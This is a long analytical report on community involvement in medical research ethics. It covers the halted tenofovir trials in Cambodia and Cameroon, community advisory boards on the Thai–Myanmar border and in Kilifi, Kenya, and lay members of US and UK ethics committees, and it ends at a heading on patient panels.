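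Lange was right that it is hard to know who speaks for a community. Page Shafer said the union was one sex workers' group among many. However, the strength of the union's claims about injury and treatment did not depend on how many women it represented.

Lange and others also suspected that foreigners were behind the protests. In *Prostitutes succeed in halting Aids drug trials in Cambodia*, Cha describes a later rally that outside activists had mostly organised by email. Fabrice Pilorge of Act Up-Paris told her he had advised the Cambodian protesters but never meant to end the trial, and conceded that the campaign would slow research. Yet the union had made its demands public more than three months before the Bangkok protest.

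*HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines* (Folayan and Peterson, 2020) reports on 62 interviews with people involved in the trials. It found that local organisations first wrote to the researchers or asked to meet them, and turned to foreign allies when this failed. Folayan belongs to a Nigerian group that took part in the dispute, so she is not neutral, but the order of events in Cambodia supports her account. PATH, a global health organisation, published case studies based on interviews with all sides. The summary of its *Preventing Prevention Trial Failures* (2009) describes the accounts as often incompatible and concludes that no single version is the real story.

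### Why outsiders could stop a trial

The researchers could ignore the union on its own, but the Cambodian protesters succeeded because they reached Hun Sen, who had the power to block the trial. Changing the decision on whether to proceed is the highest grade on the four-grade scale of influence, and these groups did it without a seat on any committee. Cameroon's ethics committee had formal authority, but its chair told France 2 that it had no money to monitor trials, and it had approved this one without him noticing the terms on treatment.

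The protesters reached the governments through the press. *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon* (Mills, Rachlis and colleagues, 2005) analysed 24 reports on the Cambodian trial and 13 on the Cameroonian one. Seventeen of the Cambodian reports mentioned the demand for long-term insurance, but only three cited interviews with investigators or officials from the trial. Only one of the 37 reports quoted a woman who might have taken part. Coverage like this could put pressure on a minister whether or not the allegations were true. In Cameroon, reports of real gaps in care appeared alongside false stories about injections of HIV.

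Drug users in Thailand had similar complaints about a trial there and attracted international attention, but the trial continued. Its lead investigator worked for Bangkok's city administration, and the national government was waging a violent war on drugs. A politician could gain by defending Cambodian women against foreign scientists, but probably not by defending people who injected drugs. The protesters' power therefore depended on whether a government found their cause useful, which has little to do with how much danger participants faced.

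The Cambodian union's power was crude, because it had asked for insurance and information and the trial was cancelled instead. In March 2005 the union wrote to Hun Sen to oppose a restart, complained that it still had no documents about the trial, and asked for a community committee to supervise the ethics of future studies.

### What the drug could do, and what the delay cost

FHI's shortened trial could not show whether tenofovir worked. Two women on the drug and six on placebo became infected, too few to rule out chance. Other trials eventually provided an answer. *The promises and challenges of pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Cáceres, Koechlin and colleagues, 2015) compiled the results below, some for tenofovir alone and some for tenofovir combined with a second drug. The last column gives the range of effects that fits the data.

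| Trial and year of results | Participants | Reduction in infections | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPrEx, 2010 | Men who have sex with men, six countries | 42% | 18 to 60% |
| Partners PrEP, 2011 | Women in Kenya and Uganda | 66% | 19 to 82% |
| FEM-PrEP, 2012 | Women in Africa | 6% | −52 to 42% |
| VOICE, 2013 | Women in Africa | −4% | −50 to 30% |
| Bangkok Tenofovir Study, 2013 | People who inject drugs, Thailand | 49% | 10 to 72% |
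| PROUD, 2015 | Men who have sex with men, United Kingdom | 86% | 58 to 96% |

The Thai trial found that the pill roughly halved infections, although the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Drug users' organisations still called the study unethical and rejected its conclusions. They objected that participants on placebo went without sterile needles while the researchers waited for infections, and the positive result did not address this objection.

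The two trials among African women failed mainly because participants did not take the pills. *Women's Experiences with Oral and Vaginal Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* (van der Straten, Stadler and colleagues, 2014) notes that VOICE participants reported taking them regularly, but blood tests pointed to widespread non-use. aidsmap reported that participants in one trial that found no effect hid their unused pills because they valued the medical care and feared that researchers would ask them to leave. Act Up-Paris had warned in 2004 that free care would mainly serve to keep women enrolled.

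The Cambodian trial should have produced its first results in 2007, and the first clear evidence that the pill protected women came in 2011, so four years is a reasonable upper limit for the delay the protests caused. Because the drug can prevent most infections, even a shorter delay could mean many avoidable cases. But the halted trials might not have settled the question. If FHI had followed all 1,200 women, with a fifth dropping out evenly over the year, the infection rates it observed would have produced about 18 infections, well short of the 30 it needed. This is a rough calculation, since those rates rest on only eight infections. The women also took the drug on no more than 69% of days, which could have made any protection harder to detect.

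The Cambodian trial looked more promising. Cha gives a yearly infection rate of 4 to 10% among the country's sex workers, which implies 19 to 48 infections in the placebo group. The trial could have given a clear answer if the women took their pills, though distrust of the people handing them out might have made a clear answer less likely.

Even an earlier answer on whether PrEP worked would not have given patients immediate access to it. The World Health Organization did not recommend PrEP for everyone at substantial risk of HIV until September 2015. *A scoping review of HIV epidemiologic, sociocultural and programmatic studies* reports that Cambodia started offering it to men who have sex with men and transgender women at the end of 2018.

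Ignoring the objections also put participants at risk. Tens of thousands of Cameroonians lacked HIV drugs at the time, so without a guarantee of treatment, a woman who contracted HIV during the trial could have died of a treatable disease. This complaint was among the cheapest to fix, since it concerned five women in Cameroon and the project had a $6.5 million grant. FHI eventually promised the women what the activists had asked for. If it had done so before enrolling anyone, it would have removed the main reason for the suspension. The researchers who delayed and the activists who demanded an immediate stop share responsibility for the lost research.

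### The Good Participatory Practice guidelines

In May 2005, the Gates Foundation brought funders, researchers and activists together in Seattle. Further consultations led to the Good Participatory Practice guidelines, which UNAIDS and AVAC published in 2007 and revised in 2011. They cover a trial from the first local enquiries to the period after it closes, and many of their recommendations match complaints made in 2004 and 2005.

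| Stage | What the research team should do | Earlier complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Before the design is settled | Study local conditions, set up advisory groups, and plan how to handle disputes | Cambodian groups did not know whom to approach |
| Writing the protocol | Discuss the design, consent process and prevention methods with local people | Thai drug users got a hearing too late |
| Before enrolment | Arrange HIV treatment for people who test positive at screening or later, and explain who pays for injuries | Treatment in Cameroon, insurance in Cambodia |
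| During the trial | Keep discussing recruitment, follow-up and how people leave the study | The Cambodian union said recruiters were hiding side effects |
| Closure and afterwards | Share the results, explain any early ending, and settle access to a successful product | Cambodian women feared they could never afford the drug |

Ethics guidance from UNAIDS and the World Health Organization now includes providing sterile needles to trial participants who inject drugs. Folayan and Peterson see changes like this as proof that many of the original objections were valid.

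They are less impressed by the guidelines as a check on researchers, because the guidelines have no legal force and the ethics committees that might enforce them are often weak in poorer countries. Researchers still control the design, decide whom to involve, and can count their meetings as evidence of engagement. Folayan and Peterson suggest treating participation as paid work, so that labour law and unions could protect participants. This would give participants bargaining power, but the two concede that it would probably give communities less of a role in designing trials. A simpler remedy would be for funders to make the guidelines a condition of their grants, as NIAID did with site boards.

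A later project in Nigeria shows what researchers can do when they take the guidelines seriously. Folayan's organisation, one of the critics in 2004, helped run this PrEP project from 2012 to 2018 with 345 couples in which one partner had HIV. *Community Inclusion in PrEP Demonstration Projects* (Reza-Paul, Lazarus and colleagues, 2019) describes how local organisations helped decide which groups would sit on the advisory boards. The project also had two social scientists at each site to look for problems. At one site, they found that staff were enrolling couples who had not had time to absorb an HIV diagnosis, and the research team worked with the staff to improve counselling. This change protected participants, but it came from the project's own monitors. The paper, whose authors include people from the project, gives no comparable example from the advisory boards.

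## Community boards at research units in Thailand and Kenya

Most of the boards attached to HIV trials in Tanzania disbanded when the trials ended, so their members had little time to improve. Two research units that run many studies in one area have kept community bodies going for much longer. The Shoklo Malaria Research Unit, on Thailand's border with Myanmar, set up one small board in 2009 to comment on all its work. A programme in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, had tried small boards but moved to a large network of residents.

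### One board for every study on the border

The Shoklo unit has studied malaria and treated patients along the Thailand–Myanmar border since 1986. Most of the people it serves are migrants or refugees from Myanmar, who would otherwise have little access to health care. In January 2009 the unit helped found the Tak Province Border Community Ethics Advisory Board. The fullest account of the board is *Motivations and perceptions of community advisory boards* (Lwin, Cheah and colleagues, 2014), whose authors include unit staff.

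The board's charter exists in English, Thai, Karen and Burmese. Under it, members would first learn about malaria and research, then advise on whether border communities would find a study acceptable and useful. They would also advise on consent, fair compensation, confidentiality and risk, and carry information between residents and the unit, including residents' views on what the unit should study. Lwin and colleagues summarise the charter as giving the board a right to advise but no veto.

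In 2012 the board had 12 members, nine men and three women. Seven lived in villages on the Myanmar side of the border and five in Thailand. They included teachers, farmers, aid workers, a pastor and a housewife. Three had only a primary education, while others had been to university and one had a master's degree. (The published schooling figures add up to 13, so one member was probably counted twice.) Each received 500 baht (about $17) per meeting, the usual rate among local charities, and some risked arrest on the way there. Official committees had assigned some members to the board, perhaps because they held a travel permit or spoke several languages, but most said they had chosen to join.

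The unit decided against having a chair for the board because it feared members would elect the most influential person and the rest would fall silent. By the time of the 2014 article, the board had met 30 times and considered 28 studies.

### The blood donors in the primaquine study

One of those studies concerned primaquine, a licensed malaria drug. A common type of malaria, *Plasmodium vivax*, can return months after treatment, and primaquine was the only drug that could prevent this. But primaquine can destroy red blood cells in people who have a common inherited deficiency of the enzyme G6PD. Doctors usually avoid giving these people the drug, so their malaria may keep coming back. The researchers wanted to test doses and safety under close supervision, in a group that would probably include people with the deficiency.

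A participant who lost too many red blood cells might suddenly need a transfusion, so the researchers proposed keeping local people on standby to give blood.

The board decided that the small risk of a participant needing an emergency transfusion was worth taking, because the results might change treatment guidelines and give many local people an effective drug. Members argued much more fiercely about the donors, who would not be participants in the study but would be asked to be available at short notice. They debated how much anyone could ask of their neighbours, and whether this request was demanding enough to deserve payment. The board had never discussed compensation for people outside a study.

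The board eventually reached a consensus on the risks, and the argument about donors grew into a wider one about who should benefit from research. The unit hoped the board would help write a single policy on payments for all its studies. Researchers wanted one because foreign sponsors followed different rules, and a position agreed with the community would help in negotiations with them.

Lwin and colleagues do not report whether the donors received any money or whether the protocol changed, so the case is better evidence of careful deliberation than of influence. But the members did examine a burden on people whom the participants' consent forms would not cover. *Engagement with migrant communities at the Thai-Myanmar border* (Khirikoekkong, Maung Lwin and colleagues, 2026) lists compensation among the subjects on which the board still advises.

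### Interviews by the unit's own facilitator

The 2014 article is based on interviews with the board's members by Khin Maung Lwin, who worked for the unit and ran the board's meetings. The research team had considered using a less familiar interviewer with a translator, but decided that Lwin's skill and good relations with members outweighed the risk that they would not speak freely about the unit. Colleagues helped write the questions, read the transcripts independently and took the draft findings back to the members. These checks could correct misunderstandings but could not recover criticisms that members had been unwilling to make to Lwin.

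For this reason, the members' praise for the facilitator is weak evidence, and their less flattering remarks are more useful. Some kept quiet in meetings because someone of higher status had already spoken, or because they were afraid of being wrong. Several had told almost nobody that they belonged to the board. One teacher thought it best not to mention her membership because she was not allowed to cross the border. Members who keep their role private can draw on their own experience, but they can hardly collect their neighbours' objections.

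The unit had also planned to seek views from outside the board. The University of Oxford's study register entry, *Evaluation of Tak Community Advisory Board*, describes interviews and group discussions with 20 people, including health workers, researchers, research participants and other residents. The 2014 article, presented as preliminary, reports only the board members' views.

### Approvals, but no recorded refusal

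Researchers still cite the board's approval. Gouws, McGready and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal gestational weight gain and pregnancy outcomes, by BMI and height*, used the records of 17,194 pregnant women to work out how much weight women in this population should gain. They list a reference number from the board and one from an Oxford ethics committee. *Culturally responsive research ethics*, a study of how local norms of deference affect participation in research, also names the board alongside two ethics committees. For *Fever and health-seeking behaviour among migrants living along the Thai-Myanmar border*, researchers consulted the board while still designing the protocol. Board members in Lusaka had complained that they became involved too late to advise on protocol design.

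In practice, researchers seek the board's agreement before they start. This is a real approval point only if a refusal would stop them, and no published account of the board names a study that it rejected. Members told Lwin that rejecting research was part of their role, but the article gives no example. Journals are a poor place to look for refusals, since researchers seldom write up a study they never ran, and a board may get a bad plan changed before it needs to refuse. But without a known refusal, an outsider cannot tell whether researchers must have the board's approval or only ask for it as a courtesy. MORU, the research network the unit belongs to, has described the board as a platform for a future Karen ethics committee, which might have clearer powers.

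A newer board has left a better record of changes. Perrone, Kanthawang and Cheah (2024), in *A hill tribe community advisory board in Northern Thailand*, describe the first year of a 15-member board in Chiang Rai, modelled on the one in Tak. Every researcher who brought it a planned study or a specific question about current work changed a document or a strategy on its advice. For example, ethics committees had recommended describing blood samples in teaspoons, but members pointed out that hill tribe communities do not normally use teaspoons. Members also noticed that a poster's question about what happens if someone refuses to take part sounded threatening in Thai. Such wording could make people afraid to refuse. The researchers who run the board wrote this account, but its examples are specific. They count as changed details on the four-grade scale.

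### Why Kilifi moved from boards to a network

The programme in Kilifi is a partnership between the Kenya Medical Research Institute (KEMRI) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. It has worked in the district hospital since 1989 and draws many of its participants from about 240,000 people living nearby. By 2001, parents were signing consent forms for more than 4,000 children a year, but many residents confused research with treatment. In *Beginning community engagement at a busy biomedical research programme*, Marsh, Kamuya and colleagues (2008) trace rumours of devil worship partly to the snakes in both organisations' logos, which some residents took for a satanic symbol.

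The programme already had boards for particular projects in four of the area's administrative districts, called locations. Chiefs, who are government officials, had selected the members. Staff wanted a body that would cover the whole area and worried that the existing channels might leave out women, young people and the most rural residents. They turned to the self-help, farming, women's and savings groups that residents had formed for themselves. A survey of ten locations found 569 active groups, a third of them unregistered. Together, the groups had roughly one active member for every 11 residents.

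These groups sent people to an open day at the research centre, where they nominated representatives for each location. The nominees attended a two-day workshop on research and participants' rights. Chiefs then called public meetings where residents could accept or reject the nominees.

Residents accepted everyone the groups had nominated, but in three locations they turned down people whom chiefs had chosen under the older system. They objected that some of these people did not live in the area, or that the selection had not been open or was politically biased. The chiefs replied that volunteers were hard to find. *Engaging Communities to Strengthen Research Ethics in Low-Income Settings* (Kamuya, Marsh and colleagues, 2013) differs from the 2008 article on how many people lost their places and how the programme replaced them, but in both accounts the public meetings affected who served.

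The programme later stopped having groups nominate representatives, because the most vulnerable people were the least likely to belong to a group. Residents instead elected 172 representatives directly at 43 public meetings, with an average attendance of 250. In *Undertaking Community Engagement for a Controlled Human Malaria Infection Study in Kenya*, Mumba, Njuguna and colleagues (2022) describe the network as a "hybrid" community advisory board with about 200 representatives, who serve for three years and then retire.

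### Whom the Kilifi members felt they represented

Kamuya and colleagues distinguish two ways of representing a community. Some people speak on its behalf, and they tend to be confident, educated and well known. Others represent it by being typical, so that their own worries are likely to be their neighbours' worries too. The programme increasingly wanted the second kind. Kamuya and colleagues compared the first network, which had about 140 members, with the local census:

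| | Residents | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53% | 44% |
| Had attended school | 42% | 100% |
| Under 30, among people aged 15 or over | 51% | 8% |
| Followed a traditional religion | 24% | 0% |

The gap in schooling looks larger than it was because the census included small children. Even so, Kamuya and colleagues understate the age difference when they call the network's members "slightly older", since so few of them were young adults.

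Members usually described themselves to the researchers as a bridge, representing residents to KEMRI and KEMRI to residents. One man said he could not represent the community without KEMRI. Some wanted to accompany field workers to people's homes, or visit those who had refused to join a study and explain why taking part mattered. Staff worried that such visits could put pressure on people. They kept the role small, partly so that representatives would remain free to criticise the programme.

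Others tried to use their position as leverage. A chairman reportedly told a meeting that representatives could "treat" or "bewitch", meaning they could speak well or badly of KEMRI. Members regularly asked for jobs, lifts, money and treatment. They persuaded the programme to double the travel refund of $2 a meeting, in an area where average rural income was below $1 a day, then began asking for more. Some neighbours accused them of selling out, a suspicion that board members in Tanzania had also faced.

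All the members filled in questionnaires, and the researchers read the minutes of 56 meetings. But the findings about loyalty come mainly from three group discussions and three interviews carried out by Dorcas Kamuya. Because she was on the programme's staff, members may have overstated how much they did for KEMRI.

### What the network changed

In Kilifi, the clearest changes were to the programme's employment practices and its relations with local residents. It began to advertise all its non-scientific jobs locally, took the logos off its vehicles and gave field workers more training. It also required every new research proposal to consider how to involve the community. By 2013 it had started a project with local schools, as representatives had often requested, and was working on rules about payments and benefits.

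Marsh and colleagues credit the network with several of these changes, but interviews with residents in 2001 and 2004 had already revealed the concerns about jobs and snakes. The network may have kept up pressure on problems the programme already knew about. The network had less power over the studies themselves. Researchers were reluctant to share decisions on reviewing research, so the programme listened to representatives' comments but kept the final say.

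A later study shows how this worked in a sensitive case. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers deliberately infected 161 healthy adults with malaria and kept them in a residence for up to 25 days. Investigators and programme staff identified the features likely to cause alarm and agreed on what to say about them. Representatives from three locations then attended meetings where they raised concerns and learned how to answer their neighbours' questions. The researchers gave volunteers extra time to talk to their families before consenting because residents had asked for it. Mumba and colleagues credit this change to community engagement as a whole, which also included large public meetings. They also take the study's completion without major interruptions as a sign that engagement helped, but this mainly shows that engagement helped the study run.

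### Selection, reach and experience

Kilifi has the stronger selection method, because residents could reject a candidate in public and now elect representatives themselves. It also reaches more people. Its first network had one representative for every 566 residents in the best-covered location and one for every 3,016 in the worst. The Tak board had grown to 19 members by June 2025, but it still serves a scattered and mobile population that speaks several languages. *Embedding voices of under-served communities in Health Research Priority Setting in Thailand* describes a separate youth group that brings in migrants aged 18 to 24.

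A small board, however, can spend an afternoon on a single protocol, as the argument over blood donors shows. Its members can also gain experience. In 2012, seven of the 12 had served since the beginning, and the women, who had kept to themselves in the first year, had become more outspoken. In Chiang Rai, Perrone and colleagues also saw discussion improve as researchers and members got to know each other, but they warn that members may come to think like the researchers.

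Kilifi's three-year terms reduce that danger, but each new group has to learn the work, and the permanent staff know most about past disputes. Members of the first network did not clearly mention the policy changes they had helped bring about. Kamuya and colleagues suggest telling members about these changes, which would also teach them what kinds of complaint get results.

### Members who need the host's clinics

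On the Thai border, a person who criticises the unit may soon need treatment there. One farmer on the Tak board said of the staff, "They treat me with more respect, otherwise I am just another patient". Two members hoped their link with the unit would raise their standing, including at its clinics, where it might bring better care. Some thought the unit had a special duty of care towards them. In Mesh's *Tak Province Border Community Ethics Advisory Board (T-CAB)*, a profile marking the board's tenth anniversary, a founding member describes sending pregnant women and people with malaria to the unit's clinics.

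According to Mesh, a website on community engagement, the board operates independently. "Semi-independent", the term Lwin, Peto and colleagues (2013) use for such boards in *The practicality and sustainability of a community advisory board*, fits this one better. The unit supplied the transport, the meeting rooms and the facilitator. Members recognised that relying on the unit for health care limited their independence. Most did not seem greatly troubled by this because, as they told one of the unit's own staff, they thought that they and the unit wanted the same things.

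This dependence can matter even if nobody threatens a member. A woman who expects to give birth at the unit's clinic has a reason to stay on good terms with its doctors. She may also fear that opposing a study would endanger the clinic, since the same organisation runs both. There is no record of a member holding back for this reason, though interviews by the facilitator were unlikely to reveal it. Keeping patients off the board would be a poor solution, because they know what the clinics are like and will bear the risks of the research. One member said he tried to imagine his pregnant relatives and speak for them.

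The problem also exists in Kilifi, where one representative expected staff to treat her like a colleague and look into her symptoms more thoroughly than a stranger's. But the programme supports care for all children at the district hospital, whether or not they take part in research, so in principle a parent can criticise a study without putting a child's treatment at risk. Kamuya and colleagues found that the programme still had to keep explaining this.

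Another approach is to keep the board separate from the research unit. *Reimagining Research Ethics Through Local Knowledge and Leadership* describes a locally led Community Ethics Advisory Board on the Thai-Myanmar border, created in response to outsider-driven research that often disregarded local knowledge. Such a board can choose its own facilitator and agenda, but its members may still need the clinics of the researchers they advise.

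## Lay members of research ethics committees

Lay members of a research ethics committee vote alongside the scientists, and the committee has the legal power to stop a study. They see the application before anyone enrols. If a lay member objects to a sentence in a consent form and the committee agrees, the researchers must change it to get approval. By contrast, nobody outside the Shoklo unit can tell whether an objection from its advisory board would stop a study.

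### The legal minimum in the United States and Britain

*45 CFR Subtitle A* (2020), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires an institutional review board to have at least five members, including at least one nonscientist and at least one person with no personal or close-family tie to the institution. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present, except in a faster procedure for some low-risk studies. The board can also require changes to a study or reject it, and it must give written reasons for a rejection.

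One person may serve as both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member. Rutgers University's worksheet *Quorum and Expertise* (2024) allows this, and lets a board meet occasionally without its unaffiliated member. The federal rules are stricter about the nonscientist, who must be present when the full board reviews a study, though the other members can outvote a lone nonscientist.

If different people fill the two seats, the nonscientist could be a lawyer on the hospital's staff and the unaffiliated member a retired researcher from elsewhere. The board would then satisfy the rules with no member from outside both science and the institution.

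US agencies have also disagreed about who is a nonscientist. According to *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* (2011), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, the drug regulator did not count nurses and pharmacists as nonscientists. The department's office for research protections, OHRP, used a looser test, asking whether a person's background would incline them to see research as a scientist does. SACHRP wanted a single definition, and thought the nonscientist seat existed so that at least one member would not identify with the researchers. OHRP counts part-time employees, students and consultants as affiliated with the institution, but not patients or former students. Paying someone to sit on the board does not make them affiliated.

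In Britain, outside authorities rather than hospitals choose the members of the committees that review hospital research. The Health Research Authority, a public body, appoints them in England, and other authorities do so in the rest of the country. Until 2026 the law also required more lay members. The Health Research Authority's *Information for potential Research Ethics Committee Members* (2024) describes committees of seven to 18 volunteers, at least a third of them lay. Under *Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015), at least half of the lay members also had to come from outside both health care and clinical research.

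Amended regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. The Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* (2026) sets out the new minimum.

| | United States | Britain before 28 April 2026 | Britain since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest committee | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Lay members it needs | One nonscientist and one unaffiliated member, who may be the same person | One third, so 3 of 7 | 1 |
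| Who appoints them | Usually the institution | A public authority | A public authority |

The required minimum number of lay members has fallen further than the actual number. In *People like you review health and social care research studies*, the Health Research Authority counts more than 280 lay people among over 900 members, or roughly 31%. Lay members hold about a third of chair and vice-chair posts. The authority could now legally let the lay share of members fall a long way.

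The definition of "lay" has changed too. The Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* excludes anyone with professional experience in health or social care, such as retired nurses. But it includes people with science degrees, hospital managers, and managers at drug companies who do not deliver research. A drug company manager may be as baffled by a protocol as any other newcomer, but their employer has an interest in getting trials approved.

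### Who speaks at the meetings

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) observed and recorded 17 board meetings at large American medical research centres. They also interviewed 15 community members, defined as members unaffiliated with the institution, and 152 other members and staff.

Boards usually assign each application to one or more reviewers, who study it closely and report to the rest. Community members were rarely the primary reviewer and expressed hesitation about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position. They were more likely than other reviewers to raise confidentiality. They played a much larger role when they were not assigned reviewers, and they then concentrated on what the consent form told participants. This is probably because assigned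 reviewers have to deal with the science, while other members can choose a subject they feel sure of.

Lidz and colleagues concluded that lay members gave a nonscientist's view of the protocol and consent form more than they represented a community. Their attention to confidentiality is still valuable, as it was at the Lusaka clinic that changed its layout after a board member's remark.

*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that chairs and primary reviewers at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most NIH funding contributed a great deal to the discussion of protocols, while other members contributed little. Most scientists on a board therefore also say little about most applications. Community members are at a disadvantage mainly because boards seldom make them primary reviewers.

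The law requires only five members on a board, but some surveys put the average at 15 or more. Candilis and colleagues suggest that smaller boards could do the work equally well. One lay member's share of the votes would rise from 7% on a board of 15 to 20% on a board of five. But an institution that shrank its board might also cut its lay members to the minimum, possibly leaving one outsider among four insiders.

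### Feeling heard

Lay members' accounts are more positive than the recordings might suggest. For *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members of institutional review boards*, Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 lay members of 11 boards by telephone. They found that 94% reported positive experiences with the scientists, although 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected. One man with a background in research asked whether two bad reactions to a drug might have occurred because patients had not taken it as instructed. He recalled that the others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and carried on talking.

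According to Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, only seven of the 32 members had received a formal orientation, which could be as little as an hour's conversation with the chair and an administrator. More than three-quarters wanted more education. In Britain, the Health Research Authority asks both lay and expert members to complete induction training and then at least five hours of training a year.

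Nonscientist members reported better experiences at the NIH, which does its own research as well as funding other institutions. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed 28 nonscientists, of whom 89% replied, and 135 scientists, of whom 62% replied. The nonscientists said they contributed actively to decisions and felt that other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research in the United States*. Some had ties to the NIH, which could have made them more comfortable among its scientists but also less independent. All served within one organisation, so the results may not apply to a typical hospital.

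A member can feel heard while saying very little. Someone who speaks once about a privacy clause and gets it changed will probably be satisfied, but will barely appear in a transcript. Members also judge themselves by what they think their job is. Nearly three-quarters of the NIH nonscientists thought their main duty was to review the consent form, so they would not see saying nothing about a drug's dose as a failure.

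Both methods leave things out. Sengupta and Lo approached more than 20 boards but gained access to members of only 11. Those members had served for more than eight years on average, so the sample probably left out people who felt ignored and resigned after a year. Recordings miss comments that members send in before the meeting, and scientists may be more polite when an observer is in the room. Neither method can show what the board would have decided without its lay members. To find that out, researchers would need to compare applications before and after review and trace each change to the person who asked for it.

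### Retired scientists in the community seat

For *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, Klitzman (2012) interviewed 46 people connected with boards at 34 American institutions. Of the interviewees, 39 were chairs, directors or administrators, so the study mostly shows what the people who run boards think of their lay members. Interviewees often could not say whom the lay members represented, or whether they should represent anyone.

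The community members on one interviewee's board included a malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. The interviewee valued both but doubted that they were what people usually mean by a community member. On another board, a woman who had been the administrator and then the chair stayed on as a community member while working as office manager for a research company whose protocols the board reviewed.

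A third interviewee praised ministers who told their congregations about studies on Sundays and helped recruit participants. Klitzman points out that the regulations do not intend this and that it can create a conflict of interest. A minister who has promoted a study will find it harder to tell the board later that something has gone wrong with it.

Boards tend to find lay members through personal contacts. *Be creative in seeking out unaffiliated members* reports that the researcher Emily Anderson interviewed lay members and found that most were first asked to serve by someone they knew. Many had previously worked for the university or served on its board. This is an easy way to fill a seat, but it favours people who already get on well with the institution.

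*Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020) shows what a board can gain from a retired scientist. Brian Butcher describes a research career of more than 50 years, including 25 years representing scientists on boards. He then offered to serve as a member of the public on the board at Ochsner, a Louisiana health system where he had once worked. He had submitted proposals to that board during his career there.

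Butcher can question an immunology protocol that most residents could not follow. He also noticed that a $50 payment might mean a lot to a struggling student and nothing to a successful businessman. But appointing him avoids the expertise gap only by adding another expert. A board could reasonably want him as a member, but it should not count on him for a newcomer's view of science.

### Is the consent form the right job?

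In nearly all of this research, lay members concentrate on consent forms. According to Relias Media, most of the members in Sengupta and Lo's survey believed they made a real contribution, particularly by making the forms clearer. There is a good argument for this focus. One chair told Klitzman that doctors know what all the words mean, so they find it very hard to read a form as someone with little schooling would. That chair's board would postpone a study over an unclear form. In Britain, Hapeshi (2015) found that committee members saw themselves as a team of people who contribute different things, and proposed calling them specialists and generalists instead of expert and lay.

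Bruce Gordon, who chairs a board in Nebraska, disagrees. In Relias Media's *Nurture input from community members*, he says boards tend to shunt these members into tasks the boards expect them to be good at, such as working on the consent form. The article argues that boards can then misjudge a study's risks because scientific experts dominate the rest of the discussion.

The division of labour makes sense for technical questions, since a teacher has no reason to check a sample size if a statistician is present. But many of the hardest questions about a trial are not technical, such as how much risk is acceptable or what the researchers owe someone who becomes ill. The Cameroon trial's form reportedly ruled out paying for the care of women who contracted HIV. A member who checked only whether the wording was clear could have passed it, but the problem was the refusal to pay, which a member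 with no medical training could have objected to.

There is also some evidence that lay people judge risk differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership and Expertise* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than US regulations would. The public may be overestimating the danger, but a board that never asks its lay members about risk will not discover the disagreement and so cannot work out who is right.

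It might help lay members to read the information sheet before the protocol. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, one member says that some people do this, reading the sheet "as if they were a participant". A lay member can then start with material that is familiar before asking whether the study itself is fair.

### How many lay members, and do votes matter?

The World Health Organization advises committees to have enough lay members to influence decisions, as Kudaibergenova and Jain (2026) report in *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. One lay member in five, the minimum in both the United States and Britain, may well be too few to do so. Two American advisory bodies have recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each board, according to the National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research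 Oversight*.

Even with a quarter of the seats, lay members could not block a study on their own. On a 12-member American board with everyone present, approval takes seven votes, so six members can block a study. Three lay members would need three others to join them, and a single lay member would need five. A committee may also decide without a vote. The British member who described how decisions are made mentioned group discussion and "occasionally voting if it comes to it".

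Extra lay members probably matter more in the discussion than in the vote count. One longtime board administrator, who was neither a scientist nor a doctor, told Klitzman that she sometimes thought her questions were stupid. A second person with the same question would make it easier to ask, but this is a guess about how groups behave, and nobody has tested it properly on ethics committees. *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, a 2026 review, concludes that a varied membership is necessary but not enough without training and a culture that values different views.

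Tumilty and colleagues found only 38 studies of any kind on the membership and expertise of ethics committees, 16 of them from the United States. They searched in February 2022, so later work is missing. Several studies reported that scientists and doctors dominate discussions and that lay members are unsure of their role. Very few examined whether membership affects decisions, and none examined the effect of including research participants' perspectives, so the case for more lay members rests mainly on argument.

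The Kyrgyz committee shows why the label can mislead. Kudaibergenova and Jain examined its letters on 138 applications and found no lay members, although its own procedures required them. The records identify only about half of the people on the panels. Lawyers and accountants filled roughly 40% of the identified places, and an American board could probably have counted them as nonscientists. The committee rejected none of the applications but asked for improvements to 62. Without a similar committee that had lay members, it is impossible to tell whether they would have made this one stricter.

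One study in the review by Tumilty and colleagues compared nonscientists on ethics committees with members of community advisory boards. The nonscientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory board members considered themselves experts on their own communities. The nonscientists were thus less confident, even though they had a vote and the board members did not. Their lower confidence may be because ethics committees define lay members as nonscientists and seat them among specialists.

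The University of Utah has tried to combine the two roles through a separate community panel, Panel C, whose members also volunteer as community members on the university's other boards. *University of Utah*, a profile by AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, describes scientists who asked to present a study to the panel and changed the consent wording after its review. This counts as a changed detail on the four-grade scale, and the evidence comes from a favourable profile. But the arrangement lets people practise reviewing studies together before they sit among scientists, perhaps as the only community member.

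## Patient panels in trial design

Researchers have tested patient involvement in clinical trials by experiment, whereas the case for lay members on ethics committees rests mainly on argument. For example, researchers randomly send people either a leaflet that patients helped to write or the usual one, then compare how many in each group join the trial. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the leaflet. Research on community advisory boards has produced no comparable evidence of cause and effect.

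### What a panel does and why funders want one

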